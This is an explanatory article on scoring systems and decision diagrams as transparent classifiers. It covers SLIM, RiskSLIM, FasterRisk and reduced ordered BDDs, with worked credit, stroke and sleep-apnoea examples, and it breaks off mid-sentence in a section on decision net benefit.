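# Scoring systems and decision diagrams as transparent classifiers

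## What scoring systems and decision diagrams are

Scoring systems and decision diagrams are two kinds of classifier, and both are usually small enough to print on one page. A classifier is a rule that uses recorded facts about a case, called features, to assign it to one of a few classes. For example, it might use a client's late payments to classify them as "will default" or "will repay", or a patient's age to help classify a tumour as "malignant" or "benign". Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) give the standard formal definition in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*. The feature space contains every combination of the features' possible values, and a classifier is a function that maps each point in that space to a class. Six yes/no features, for example, make a space of 2⁶ = 64 points, and the classifier must assign a class to all 64, including combinations nobody has yet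 seen.

Experts can write such a rule by hand, but in machine learning a program selects it using training data, which are past cases whose true class is already known. A rule can fit these cases well and still fail on new ones because it fits chance patterns in the sample, so researchers hold back a second set of cases, the test data, and count the rule's errors on them. Hu, Huguet and Siala (2022), in *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for classification*, therefore aim for a classifier that matches the training examples as accurately as possible and generalises to unseen ones.

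Much of machine learning produces classifiers that are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they work. A random forest is one example, even though its parts are simple. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) describes it as a collection of decision trees that each vote for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. A person can follow one small tree, but not several hundred trees and the tally of their votes.

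A model can be a black box because it is too large to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. In *Optimized Scoring Systems*, Rudin and Ustun describe the case of Glen Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record who lost his chance of parole because someone had miscalculated his score on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. He had little means of contesting the score or finding out how it was calculated. They also cite *People v. Chubbs*, in which a California appeals court ruled that companies selling software for criminal evidence need not reveal how it works. Secrecy and complexity are separate problems. Publishing every line of a large forest of decision trees would not make it understandable. A small model avoids that complexity, but even a table of six numbers is a black box to the defendant until the vendor publishes it.

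Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list scoring systems, rule lists and decision trees as examples of transparent models, meaning models whose structure and predictions people can understand directly. Whether these models count as transparent depends on how one defines transparency, but scoring systems and decision diagrams themselves have exact definitions.

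### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, define it as the sign of a weighted sum:

ŷ = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features, w₁ to wₚ are whole-number weights (the points), and ŷ is the predicted class, +1 or −1. Adding a feature that equals 1 for everybody, with minus the threshold as its weight, puts the threshold into the same formula. A sum above zero then gives +1, and any other sum gives −1.

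This is a linear classifier with whole-number weights. It is a scoring system because nearly all the weights are zero, so those features drop out of the table, and the remaining weights are small enough for mental arithmetic. Vidal and Ferry point out that such models leave out interactions between features, so high blood pressure adds the same number of points whether the patient is 40 or 80.

The best-known scoring system is CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The patient gets 1 point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). A table converts the total into a one-year risk of stroke, which rises from 1.9% at 0 points to 5.9% at 3 points and 18.2% at 6. Rudin and Ustun call CHADS2 arguably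 the most widely used predictive model in medicine.

CHADS2 is a risk score because its output is a probability. Other scoring systems output only a yes or a no. Rudin and Ustun give one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It adds 2 points for release between the ages of 18 and 24, 2 for five or more prior arrests and 1 for a prior misdemeanour arrest, subtracts 1 for no prior arrests and 1 for release at 40 or over, and predicts an arrest if the total exceeds 1. Scoring systems date back at least to Burgess's 1928 work on parole violation. Later examples from criminal justice include the Salient Factor Score and the Ohio Risk Assessment System. Hospitals use the APACHE scores to estimate the risk of death in intensive care, and lenders use scoring models to judge credit. Panels of experts drew up many scoring systems without using data, as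 *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) notes. Others came from rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for probabilities.

A credit example is small enough to carry through the rest of the definitions. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, worked with the records of 29,986 credit-card clients in Taiwan, and the task was to predict which clients would default on a payment. For each experiment they drew 500 clients at random as training data and tested on everyone else. One of the resulting scoring systems looks like this:

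| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Payment delay of 1 or more, PAY_0 | 5 |
| Payment delay of 1 or more, PAY_2 | 5 |
| Payment delay of 1 or more, PAY_6 | 2 |
| High payment amount, PAY_AMT6 | 2 |
| University education | 2 |
| Female | 2 |
| **Flag as a likely defaulter if the total exceeds** | **10** |

The PAY labels are the dataset's names for repayment records from different months. The system gives a client 2 points for being a woman, which raises a question of fairness but does not affect how the arithmetic works. The system classified 84.2% of the training cases and 80% of the test cases correctly.

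A client with delays in both 5-point rows and no other listed feature scores 5 + 5 = 10, which does not exceed the threshold of 10, so the system does not flag them. A second client with the same two delays and a university education scores 12 and is flagged. A client with neither of the two large delays can score at most 8 and is never flagged. The rule therefore flags anyone who has both large delays and at least one of the four smaller features, or one large delay and at least three of the smaller features (5 + 6 = 11).

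Different points can produce the same rule. If each large delay gets 2 points instead of 5, each smaller feature gets 1 point instead of 2, and the threshold drops from 10 to 4, all 64 possible clients get the same verdict as before. Langlade and colleagues could not have found this simpler version, because they restricted every weight, including the threshold, to a fixed list of values (0, ±1, ±2, ±5, ±10 and so on) that does not contain 4. A reader of the original table might well conclude that a PAY_0 delay counts two and a half times as much as a degree, but in the second table, which gives the same classifier, it counts twice as much.

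### Decision diagrams

To classify an input with a decision diagram, one starts at the top question and follows the branch for each answer until a branch ends in a class. Formally, the diagram is a rooted directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows, with one starting node (the root) and no path that returns to an earlier node. Internal nodes hold the questions and terminal nodes hold the classes. Branches may rejoin, which *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* describes as a node having several parents.

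Decision trees and rule lists are special cases of decision diagrams. In a decision tree the branches never rejoin, so only one path leads from the root to any node. A rule list is a chain of the form "if this, then class A; else if that, then class B; else …", where a case leaves the chain at the first condition it satisfies. Some scoring systems can also be written as rule lists. One from Ustun and colleagues, which predicts violent crime among young people raised in out-of-home care, gives −10 for a history of petty theft, +9 for past weapon use, −9 for ever having had a job, and −1 to everybody. The total exceeds zero only for someone who has used a weapon, has no history of petty theft and has never had a job, so this rule list makes the same predictions: "if petty theft, then no; else if no weapon use, then no; else if a job, then no; else yes".

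A binary decision diagram, or BDD, has only yes/no features. It is ordered if every path takes the features in the same sequence, though a path may skip some of them. Hu and colleagues also require their BDDs to be reduced, which means that no question has two answers leading to the same place and no two separate nodes have identical diagrams beneath them. Once the order of the features is fixed, every yes/no rule has exactly one reduced ordered BDD, so the two credit tables above have the same diagram despite their different points. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5 and 30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007, which accept exactly the same cases.

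Other diagrams are less strict. The decision graphs of Huang and colleagues can test the same feature more than once along a path, for instance whether someone is over 30 and later whether they are over 40. *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification* (Florio, Martins and colleagues, 2022) allows a single node to test a weighted sum of many features. A diagram with only one such node is a linear classifier, possibly with dozens of decimal weights. The number of nodes is therefore a fair measure of how much there is to read only when each node tests a single feature.

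Engineers have long used decision diagrams to design and verify circuits. As classifiers, decision diagrams are much rarer than trees, mainly because they are harder to learn from data, but people also draw them by hand. *Structure-Aware Optimization of Decision Diagrams for Health Guidance via Integer Programming* (Shimaoka, Kurume and colleagues, 2026) reports that public bodies in Japan frequently use them to decide which citizens to advise to see a medical worker after a health check, because the diagrams make the decision easy to interpret. The questions are about test results, such as whether a blood-sugar marker has reached 6.5, and each terminal node specifies contact by mail, e-mail or telephone, or no contact.

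### One rule, written as a diagram and as a tree

Any scoring system over yes/no features has an equivalent ordered BDD. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, worked out how to build one for naive Bayes classifiers, which likewise add up a weight for each feature and compare the sum with a threshold. Their central observation is that two paths can lead to the same node whenever the same answers to the remaining questions would always give the same class on both. The method repeatedly extends every open branch by one feature and then merges the nodes that have become equivalent, a step that Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) call "expand-then-merge" in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*.

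For the credit score, we take the two 5-point features first, then the four 2-point features in the order of the table. A flag requires a total of at least 11.

The root tests for the PAY_0 delay. The client then has 0 or 5 points, so the second level has two nodes, both of which test for the PAY_2 delay. After that test, the total is 0, 5 or 10. A client with 0 can no longer reach 11, so that branch ends at "no flag". A client with 5 has a delay in only one of the two records and needs three of the four smaller features, whichever record it was, so the two routes to 5 merge into one node. A client with 10 needs just one of the four. The third level therefore has two nodes, one for a total of 5 and one for 10.

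The fourth level has three nodes. A client who needed three of four now needs two of the remaining three after a yes, or all three after a no. A client who needed one of four is flagged after a yes and needs one of the remaining three after a no.

The merger at the fifth level is less obvious. Someone with one large delay and the first two smaller features has 9 points and needs 2 more, while someone with both large delays and neither of those features has 10 points and needs 1 more. Every remaining feature is worth 2 points, so each of them needs only one of the two remaining features, and they can share a node. To identify such cases, Abío and colleagues attach to each node an interval containing all the remaining limits that lead to the same decisions. The other node on this level holds the clients with 7 points, who need both features. The sixth level tests the last feature, which decides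 the outcome for everyone who reaches it.

| Level | Question | What a flag still requires | Nodes in the diagram | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PAY_0 delay? | 11 points | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | PAY_2 delay? | 11 points; or 6 points | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | PAY_6 delay? | three of the last four features; or one of four | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | High payment amount? | two of the last three; all three; or one of three | 3 | 5 |
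| 5 | University education? | one of the last two; or both | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | Female? | this feature | 1 | 7 |
| Total | | | 11 | 25 |

The diagram classifies the two earlier clients correctly. The first answers yes, yes, no, no, no, no and gets no flag. The second answers yes, yes, no, no, yes and gets the flag at the fifth question, without needing the sixth. A client with neither large delay is finished after two questions. In practice, the score uses one short table for everybody, while the diagram has more parts but uses only a few of them for any one client.

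Without merging, as the last column of the table shows, a tree with the same order of questions needs 25 question nodes. Three of them cover the two large delays. The part that checks for three of the four smaller features takes 9 nodes and appears twice, because two different branches lead to it. The part that checks for one of the four takes another 4, and 3 + 9 + 9 + 4 = 25. Asking the questions in the opposite order, smaller features first, increases the tree to 33 nodes and leaves the diagram at 11.

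With arbitrary weights, the diagram can become very large. Chan and Darwiche prove an upper limit that grows roughly as 2 to the power n/2 for n yes/no features (23 question nodes for six features). Abío and colleagues present a family of weighted sums whose diagrams are exponentially large under every order of the features, but these sums need enormous weights that would be impractical on a bedside card. Scoring systems have smaller diagrams because their points are small. If all the points are positive and add up to S, only S + 1 different running totals are possible, so no level of the diagram needs more than S + 1 nodes.

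Not every decision diagram can be converted into a scoring system. Diagrams over yes/no features can express any rule, but a scoring system can express only rules in which each feature raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. *Learning Decision Diagrams for Classification via Local Search* (van Dijk, 2025) gives the example of a rule that classes people as high risk if they are men over 60, or if they both smoke and are overweight. No assignment of points to these four features can reproduce it. The points for "male" and "over 60" would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would those for "smokes" and "overweight", so all four would total more than twice the threshold. But a younger man who smokes and is not overweight must score no more than the threshold, and so must an overweight woman over 60 who does not smoke. Between them, these two people also have each of the four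 features once, so the same four numbers would have to total no more than twice the threshold.

### Replication and fragmentation

The doubled block in the credit tree is an example of replication, where identical subtrees appear at different places in one tree. The last question in the example occurs seven times in the tree and once in the diagram. The replication is mild here because the rule has only six features. Vidal and Ferry mention two types of rule for which a tree can need exponentially many leaves while a diagram stays compact. One is the counting rule ("at least so many of these features"), which is closely related to the credit score. The other is the exclusive-or pattern, which in its general form flags a case when an odd number of features are present. A diagram for this pattern only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs only two nodes per level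 after the first. For ten features, that makes 19 question nodes, while a tree needs 1,023.

Fragmentation means that nodes deep in a tree may receive hardly any training cases, because each case follows a single path from the root and each split divides the cases among more branches. Suppose 500 training clients pass through the credit tree and every answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. Each of the seven nodes on the sixth level then receives one client in 32, or about 16. In the diagram, the seven paths lead to a single node, which receives about 109.

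This replication matters when a program has to find the rule, but not when someone applies a finished rule or converts one form into another, as above. The program chooses each question by looking at the training cases that reach that node, and with replication it has to find the same subtree several times, each time from a different and smaller share of the data. In van Dijk's illustration, with 50 cases and the high-risk rule just described, 16 cases reach the least-visited question node of the diagram and 4 reach that of the tree, which is very little evidence for choosing a question. Florio and colleagues count it among the main advantages of diagrams that the number of nodes on a level need not grow exponentially with depth, so a diagram can have many questions in succession before too few cases remain to learn from.

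## How scoring systems are learned with few, small whole-number points

Ten whole-number coefficients between −10 and 10 allow 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, different scoring systems. The two older ways of setting points, by expert panel or by rounding regression coefficients, do not involve searching through these possibilities. Newer methods choose the points by solving an optimisation problem that includes the limits on size.

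### Expert panels and rounding

*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) gives an example of each older practice. A panel chose the points for CHADS2 by agreement. The makers of SAPS II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, fitted a logistic regression, multiplied its coefficients by 10 and rounded them to the nearest whole number.

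A logistic regression adds up a weight for each feature, subtracts a constant, and converts the result s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A result above zero means a risk above 50%. In the invented example below, a regression for some illness gives the weights in the second column and flags a patient whose total exceeds 2.6. Four yes/no features make 16 possible patients, and the last row shows how many of them are classified differently after each kind of rounding.

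| Feature | Regression | Rounded | One point each | Scaled to a maximum of 5, then rounded | A smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past stroke | 2.4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| High blood pressure | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Smoker | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Flag if the total exceeds** | **2.6** | **3** | **1** | **5** | **3** |
| Changed verdicts, out of 16 | – | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

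Plain rounding drops smoking from the score. It also raises the threshold while lowering every weight, so a patient with a past stroke and high blood pressure now scores 3 and is no longer flagged. Giving each feature one point can't match the regression at any threshold, because the regression flags a smoker with a past stroke but not a smoker with diabetes, and both would score 2.

Scaling before rounding keeps all the verdicts but distorts the risks. For the patient with a past stroke and high blood pressure, the regression gives 3.8 − 2.6 = 1.2, a risk of 77%. The scaled score gives 8 − 5 = 3, which the same formula converts to 95%. The smaller points in the last column also keep all the verdicts. Plain rounding doesn't find these points because it rounds each coefficient separately, without checking how this affects the patients' results.

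These failures also occur with real data. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2019) built scores to predict which bank customers would open an account after a marketing call. Plain rounding turned every coefficient into zero, so the resulting score gave everyone the same risk, 11.9%. Because 11.3% of the customers did open an account, the score looked very accurate on average, but it could not distinguish between customers.

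### The SLIM problem

The Supersparse Linear Integer Model, or SLIM, looks for the whole numbers directly. Write w for the list of coefficients (the points, together with minus the threshold), xᵢ for the features of training case i, and yᵢ for its true class, +1 or −1. With N training cases, the problem is:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≤ 0] + C₀‖w‖₀ + ε‖w‖₁, subject to w ∈ L

The first term is the 0–1 loss, the share of training cases that the score gets wrong. When a prediction is right, the total w·xᵢ has the same sign as yᵢ, so their product is positive. The bracket equals 1 for every case where the product is zero or negative. Most learning methods replace this count with a smooth substitute that is quicker to minimise, but a single outlier far on the wrong side of the threshold can then shift all the coefficients towards fitting it. In the 0–1 loss, an outlier counts as at most one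 error, however far out it lies.

The second term adds a penalty C₀ for every feature with non-zero points, but not for the threshold. Because the loss is a share of cases, C₀ is the largest drop in training accuracy that SLIM allows in order to remove one feature. With 500 cases and C₀ = 0.01, a feature has to prevent at least five errors to be included. Ustun and Rudin (2014) also express the penalty as a number of training errors in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, an earlier version of the framework. If C₀ is below 1/(NP), where P is the number of features, the penalties for all the features add up to less than the loss from one error, so the solver finds the most accurate table that L allows. If C₀ is above 1 − 1/N, the solver includes no features.

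The penalty for including a feature can also differ between features. If doctors prefer one test to another, adding 0.02 to the second test's penalty requires it to add two extra percentage points of accuracy. For a feature with M missing values filled in by estimate, Ustun and Rudin suggest adding M/N to the penalty.

The third term adds up the sizes of the points and multiplies them by a tiny number ε, which only breaks ties. The two credit tables in the previous section classify every client the same way and use the same six features, so they tie on the first two terms. The sizes of the points add up to 18 in one table and 8 in the other, so SLIM would choose the table with 8. The third term also makes the coefficients coprime, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides all of them. This term must always be smaller than the penalty for one error or one feature. With 500 cases, C₀ = 0.01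 and point sizes that add up to at most 100, any ε below 0.00002 keeps the term under 0.002, the penalty for one error.

L is the finite set of allowed coefficients, for example all whole numbers from −10 to 10.

To solve the problem, Ustun and Rudin rewrite it as a mixed-integer program. Each case gets an unknown ψᵢ that is 0 or 1, with the constraint

Mᵢψᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1, say 0.5. With yes/no features, a correctly classified case has yᵢ(w·xᵢ) of at least 1, so the right-hand side is negative and ψᵢ can stay at 0. For an error the right-hand side is at least 0.5, which forces ψᵢ to 1. Mᵢ is a constant large enough to satisfy the constraint even for the worst possible table. A similar unknown αⱼ records whether feature j has any points: the constraint −10αⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ 10αⱼ leaves wⱼ = 0 as the only option when αⱼ is 0. The solver then minimises the average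 of the ψs plus the penalties.

Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. They first let the whole-number unknowns take fractional values, which gives an easier problem whose best value cannot be worse than that of the original. They then split the possibilities, for instance into tables with at most 2 points for age and tables with at least 3, and compute a bound for each part. They discard any part whose bound is worse than the value of the best table found so far. When no part is left, that table is provably optimal. The bounds depend on the constants Mᵢ. If these are needlessly large, the relaxed problem can account for an error by setting ψᵢ to a tiny fraction, and the bound becomes useless. A finite L helps because it makes it possible to calculate the smallest safe constant.

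Early attempts to minimise the 0–1 loss exactly could handle at most 200 cases, according to Ustun and Rudin. Vidal and Ferry report that general-purpose solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. In the SLIM experiments, the solver had at most ten minutes for each program. It proved its tables optimal for four of the eight public datasets. For the other four, it found accurate and sparse tables but did not prove every one optimal. On one of those four, a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, a five-line table separated the poisonous from the edible ones without an error in testing. The Lasso, a standard method that shrinks decimal coefficients and sets some to zero, needed 21 coefficients to do the same.

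### Hard caps, sign rules and a score for sleep apnoea

A penalty trades size against accuracy, but sometimes a user has a fixed limit on size. Since the αs already count the features, a limit of five adds one constraint to the program: α₁ + α₂ + … + α_P ≤ 5. A sign rule such as "high blood pressure must never lower the risk" becomes wⱼ ≥ 0. Constraints can also make some features depend on others. For example, α(heart attack) + α(hypertension) ≤ 2α(stroke) allows the first two features only in a table that also includes stroke.

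The ψs let a user limit particular kinds of error. This matters when one class is rare. If 1% of patients have a heart attack, a model that never predicts one is 99% accurate. Instead of maximizing accuracy, a user can cap the false positive rate, which is the share of patients without a heart attack whom the score flags, and ask for the table that correctly flags the most heart attacks within that limit.

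Ustun and Rudin used all these tools with the sleep laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital, on 1,922 patients and 33 yes/no features. Sleep apnoea is a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and 76.9% of these patients had it. The doctors asked for a false positive rate of at most 20%, no more than five features, and signs that agreed with medical knowledge. After an hour of computing, SLIM produced this table:

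| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |
| **Predict sleep apnoea if the total exceeds** | **1** |

In ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the patients and tests on the rest, SLIM's tables caught 61.4% of the patients with apnoea and wrongly flagged 20.9% of those without it. The second figure is slightly above the limit because the limit applies only to the training data. The Lasso caught 29.3%, and a related method, the elastic net, caught 44.2%. Neither method can limit the false positive rate directly, so the researchers ran the elastic net with 975,000 different settings, of which 1% met all three requirements, while SLIM needed only one setting. Rounding the chosen Lasso model's coefficients (0.13, 0.12 and −0.26) and constant (−0.17)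 to the nearest whole number would have reduced them all to zero.

The doctors turned the table into a rule of thumb. It predicts apnoea in a man who is 60 or over, has hypertension or has a body mass index of at least 30. For a woman, it requires a body mass index of at least 40 and either hypertension or an age of 60 or over. The rule matches the table for men but omits a case for women. A woman of 60 or over with hypertension scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which exceeds the threshold whatever her weight. The table therefore predicts apnoea in a woman who meets any two of three conditions, which are being 60 or over, having hypertension and having a body mass index of at least 40.

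### Why small whole numbers can be enough

Restricting the points to whole numbers might seem bound to cost accuracy. Ustun and Rudin prove that it need not cost any on the training data if the range is large enough. Take any linear classifier with decimal coefficients. Let γ now stand for the distance from its boundary to the nearest training case, and let X be the length of the longest feature vector (for yes/no features, the square root of the largest number of yes answers). If whole numbers from −Λ to Λ are available and

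Λ > X√P / (2γ)

then some choice of whole numbers makes no more training errors than the decimal classifier.

Scaling the decimal coefficients until the square root of the sum of their squares equals Λ puts every case's total at least Λγ away from zero. Rounding then moves each coefficient by at most ½, so no total can move by more than X√P/2. If Λγ is greater than X√P/2, rounding cannot change the sign of any total.

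The formula usually gives a larger range than necessary. In the invented example above, the closest patients lie only 0.2 from the threshold. With the threshold counted as a fifth coefficient, the formula gives a range up to 51, although the points 3, 2, 2 and 1 are enough. A few borderline cases can therefore make the calculated range much larger. Ignoring the k − 1 cases nearest the boundary gives a smaller range but can add up to k − 1 errors.

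The other theoretical result concerns new cases. A search through trillions of tables might find one that fits the training data by luck, but because the number of tables is finite, there is a limit to how much luck can contribute. For a single table fixed in advance, the chance that its training error is more than g below its true error is at most e^(−2Ng²). For |L| tables, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most |L| times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for g gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every table in L satisfies

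true error ≤ training error + √((ln|L| + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

Ten whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10 allow 21¹⁰ ≈ 17 trillion tables, so ln|L| = 10 × ln 21 ≈ 30.4. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) ≈ 3.0. With 5,000 training cases, the gap is √((30.4 + 3.0)/(2 × 5,000)) ≈ 0.058. So, with 95% confidence, none of these tables has a true error rate more than 5.8 percentage points above its training error rate.

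The gap depends much more on the number of cases than on the range of the points. Allowing points from −100 to 100 raises it only to 0.075, while cutting the training data to 500 cases raises it to 0.18, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Using fewer features also narrows the gap. For the apnoea data, with a threshold between −100 and 100, it is about 0.17 if all 33 features can have points and about 0.10 if at most five can. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training data, so it does not apply to a hospital whose patients are different.

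### RiskSLIM and calibrated risks

SLIM tunes a table for one decision. A doctor who chooses between several treatments needs a risk, and the 0–1 loss gives no reason for a total of 5 to mean a higher risk than a total of 3, since both are simply above the threshold. RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin developed for risk scores, therefore replaces the 0–1 loss with the logistic loss:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ))) + C₀‖w‖₀, subject to w ∈ L

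This loss is high for confident mistakes. With a total of 3, the loss is 0.05 for a case that has the outcome and 3.05 for one that does not. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the total into a risk, so totals of −1, 0, 1 and 2 always correspond to risks of 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Doubling all the points would leave yes/no predictions unchanged but would change these risks, so the overall size of the points has to fit the data too.

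The predicted risks should be calibrated, meaning that about 27% of people with a predicted risk of 27% should have the outcome. The calibration error is the average difference between predicted and observed risk. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both measures are needed because the bank score that gave everybody a risk of 11.9% had a very low calibration error but an AUC of 0.5.

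The logistic loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function, but the fastest solvers need straight lines and planes. A plane that touches the bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else, so several such planes together approximate the bowl without rising above it. A standard cutting-plane algorithm finds the best whole-number table for this approximation, calculates the true loss there, adds a new plane at that point and repeats. The approximate problem gives a lower bound on the best possible value, and the best table found so far gives an upper bound. The optimality gap is the difference between the two bounds divided by the upper bound, and a gap of 0% proves that no table is better than the best one found.

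This works badly with whole numbers because the algorithm must fully solve a harder problem in each round. On artificial data with 20 features and 50,000 cases, the standard algorithm stalled at its 86th round and still had a poor score after six hours. RiskSLIM uses a "lattice" version that runs a single branch-and-bound search, solves only easy problems with fractional values along the way, and adds a plane whenever the search reaches a whole-number table. On the same data it found a good score in nine minutes, after adding 4,655 planes. It reads the training data only to calculate a plane, so the computing time for a given number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases.

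Two shortcuts speed up the search. One rounds a fractional solution one coefficient at a time, choosing the rounding that gives the lowest loss at each step. The other starts with a whole-number table and changes one coefficient at a time until no such change improves it.

Ustun and Rudin gave the solver up to 20 minutes on each of six datasets and limited each scoring system to at most five features, with points from −5 to 5. The table compares the results with the two kinds of rounding, each on its weaker measure. Plain rounding tends to rank people poorly because it loses features, while rescaling tends to distort the risks.

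| Dataset | Cases | AUC, plain rounding | AUC, RiskSLIM | Calibration error, rescaled rounding | Calibration error, RiskSLIM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 32,561 | 0.787 | 0.854 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Mammograms | 961 | 0.832 | 0.843 | 16.2% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 0.890 | 0.989 | 8.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Re-arrest | 22,530 | 0.555 | 0.699 | 24.2% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
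| Spam | 4,601 | 0.620 | 0.928 | 29.5% | 11.7% | 27.8% |
| Bank marketing | 41,188 | 0.574 | 0.760 | 11.2% | 1.3% | 3.5% |

The solver proved optimality for only two of the six. For the spam data, whose features are continuous word frequencies, a considerably better score might still exist.

Careful rounding came closer to RiskSLIM than the results in the table. The researchers also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions, rounded their coefficients, improved the results with the single-coefficient shortcut and kept the best. This matched RiskSLIM on both measures on the bank data. On the income data it reached a slightly lower loss (0.383 against 0.385), which was possible because RiskSLIM's solver had not finished.

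Exact search made a larger difference when the score had to meet many conditions at once. Ustun and Rudin used 5,427 recordings of brain activity to build a score that predicts seizures in intensive-care patients. Doctors wanted at most four features, no redundant ones and few cut-offs to check, which added 20 constraints to the program. RiskSLIM solved it to proven optimality within 20 minutes and reached an AUC of 0.801. Only 12% of the rounded and improved regressions met the conditions, and the best of them reached 0.745. Someone who had tried only rounding might have blamed the doctors' conditions for the lower AUC. The proof of optimality prevents that mistake, because if a provably optimal score fits the data badly, the conditions are too strict. A fifth feature would have raised the AUC to 0.816, but the doctors decided that this was not worth the extra checking.

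### FasterRisk and the return of rounding

FasterRisk, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives up the proof of optimality for speed. *RegScore* (Grzeszczyk, Szczepański and colleagues, 2025) describes its three steps. It first uses beam search to find a sparse logistic regression with decimal coefficients, adding one feature at a time and keeping the best few candidates at each size. This assumes that a good model with five features contains a good model with four. FasterRisk then collects a pool of different models that are nearly as good as the best one, and finally rounds their coefficients to whole numbers.

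Before rounding, FasterRisk multiplies the coefficients by various factors to find which one gives the best result after rounding. In the invented example, multiplying the weights 2.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 0.4 and the threshold of 2.6 by 1.3 and then rounding gives the smaller score in the last column: 3, 2, 2 and 1, with a threshold of 3. The method divides by the same factor when it converts a total into a risk. The patient with a past stroke and high blood pressure then gets a risk of 82%, much closer to the regression's 77% than the 95% from simple rescaling.

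In a comparison by Grzeszczyk and colleagues on patients with suspected pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), FasterRisk reached 85.4% accuracy and RiskSLIM 85.2%, each with five features. The pool also gives an expert several good scores to choose from.

### Simpler tables: cut-offs, checklists and early stopping

Measurements such as blood pressure need cut-offs before they can be used in a scoring table. Ustun and Rudin let the solver choose the cut-offs by turning every useful one into its own yes/no feature. With N cases, each measurement has at most N − 1 of them. Extra constraints can limit the number per measurement, to three for instance, and require all the points for one measurement to have the same sign, so that the score cannot rise with age and then fall.

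A checklist goes further and gives every item one point. In one SLIM variant, the points can only be 0 or 1, and the solver picks the items and how many of them a case must satisfy. For a breast cancer dataset, it chose eight measurements and required five, with a test error of 4.8%, compared with 3.4% for the ordinary SLIM score. Zhang and colleagues developed optimal checklists in 2021, also with mixed-integer programming. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* that the solver can select only from the yes/no features that somebody has already prepared.

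Probabilistic scoring lists put the features in a fixed order and give a risk for every running total, so the user can stop as soon as the risk is clear enough. This suits cases where the later features are expensive tests. Stopping early can work with the credit score in the previous section, where a client with neither of the two large delays needs only two questions.

### Other objectives: ranking and net benefit

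RiskSLIM improves the AUC only indirectly, through the logistic loss. The AUC is hard to maximise directly because it jumps whenever two cases swap places in the ranking. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* replaces it with a lower bound that a solver for linear problems can handle. The method compares every case that has the outcome with every case that does not. The penalty for a pair is 0 if the case with the outcome scores at least one point higher, 1 if the two tie, and larger the further the case without the outcome is ahead. The method also limits the number of questions instead of the number of lines in the table, so several age bands count as one question.

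With four to eight questions and points of at most 2, this method had the best average test AUC on three of four datasets: 0.619 for deaths after lung surgery, 0.987 for mushrooms and 0.856 for income. Its lead on the surgery data over a rounded version of the same method was only 0.003, well within the margin of error. On the bank data, this method reached 0.634, while a simple method that adds features one at a time reached 0.686. The number of pairs grows so fast that the solver could use only 300 training cases, which in the bank data include about 34 customers who opened an account. Solving took from about 10 seconds to two minutes. All the rival methods rounded their coefficients, so it remains unclear whether the new objective is better than RiskSLIM's.

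A good ranking can still lead to poor decisions if the score is least reliable around the threshold that doctors actually use. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, therefore optimise the benefit of acting on the score. For someone who acts whenever the risk is at least p, the net benefit is

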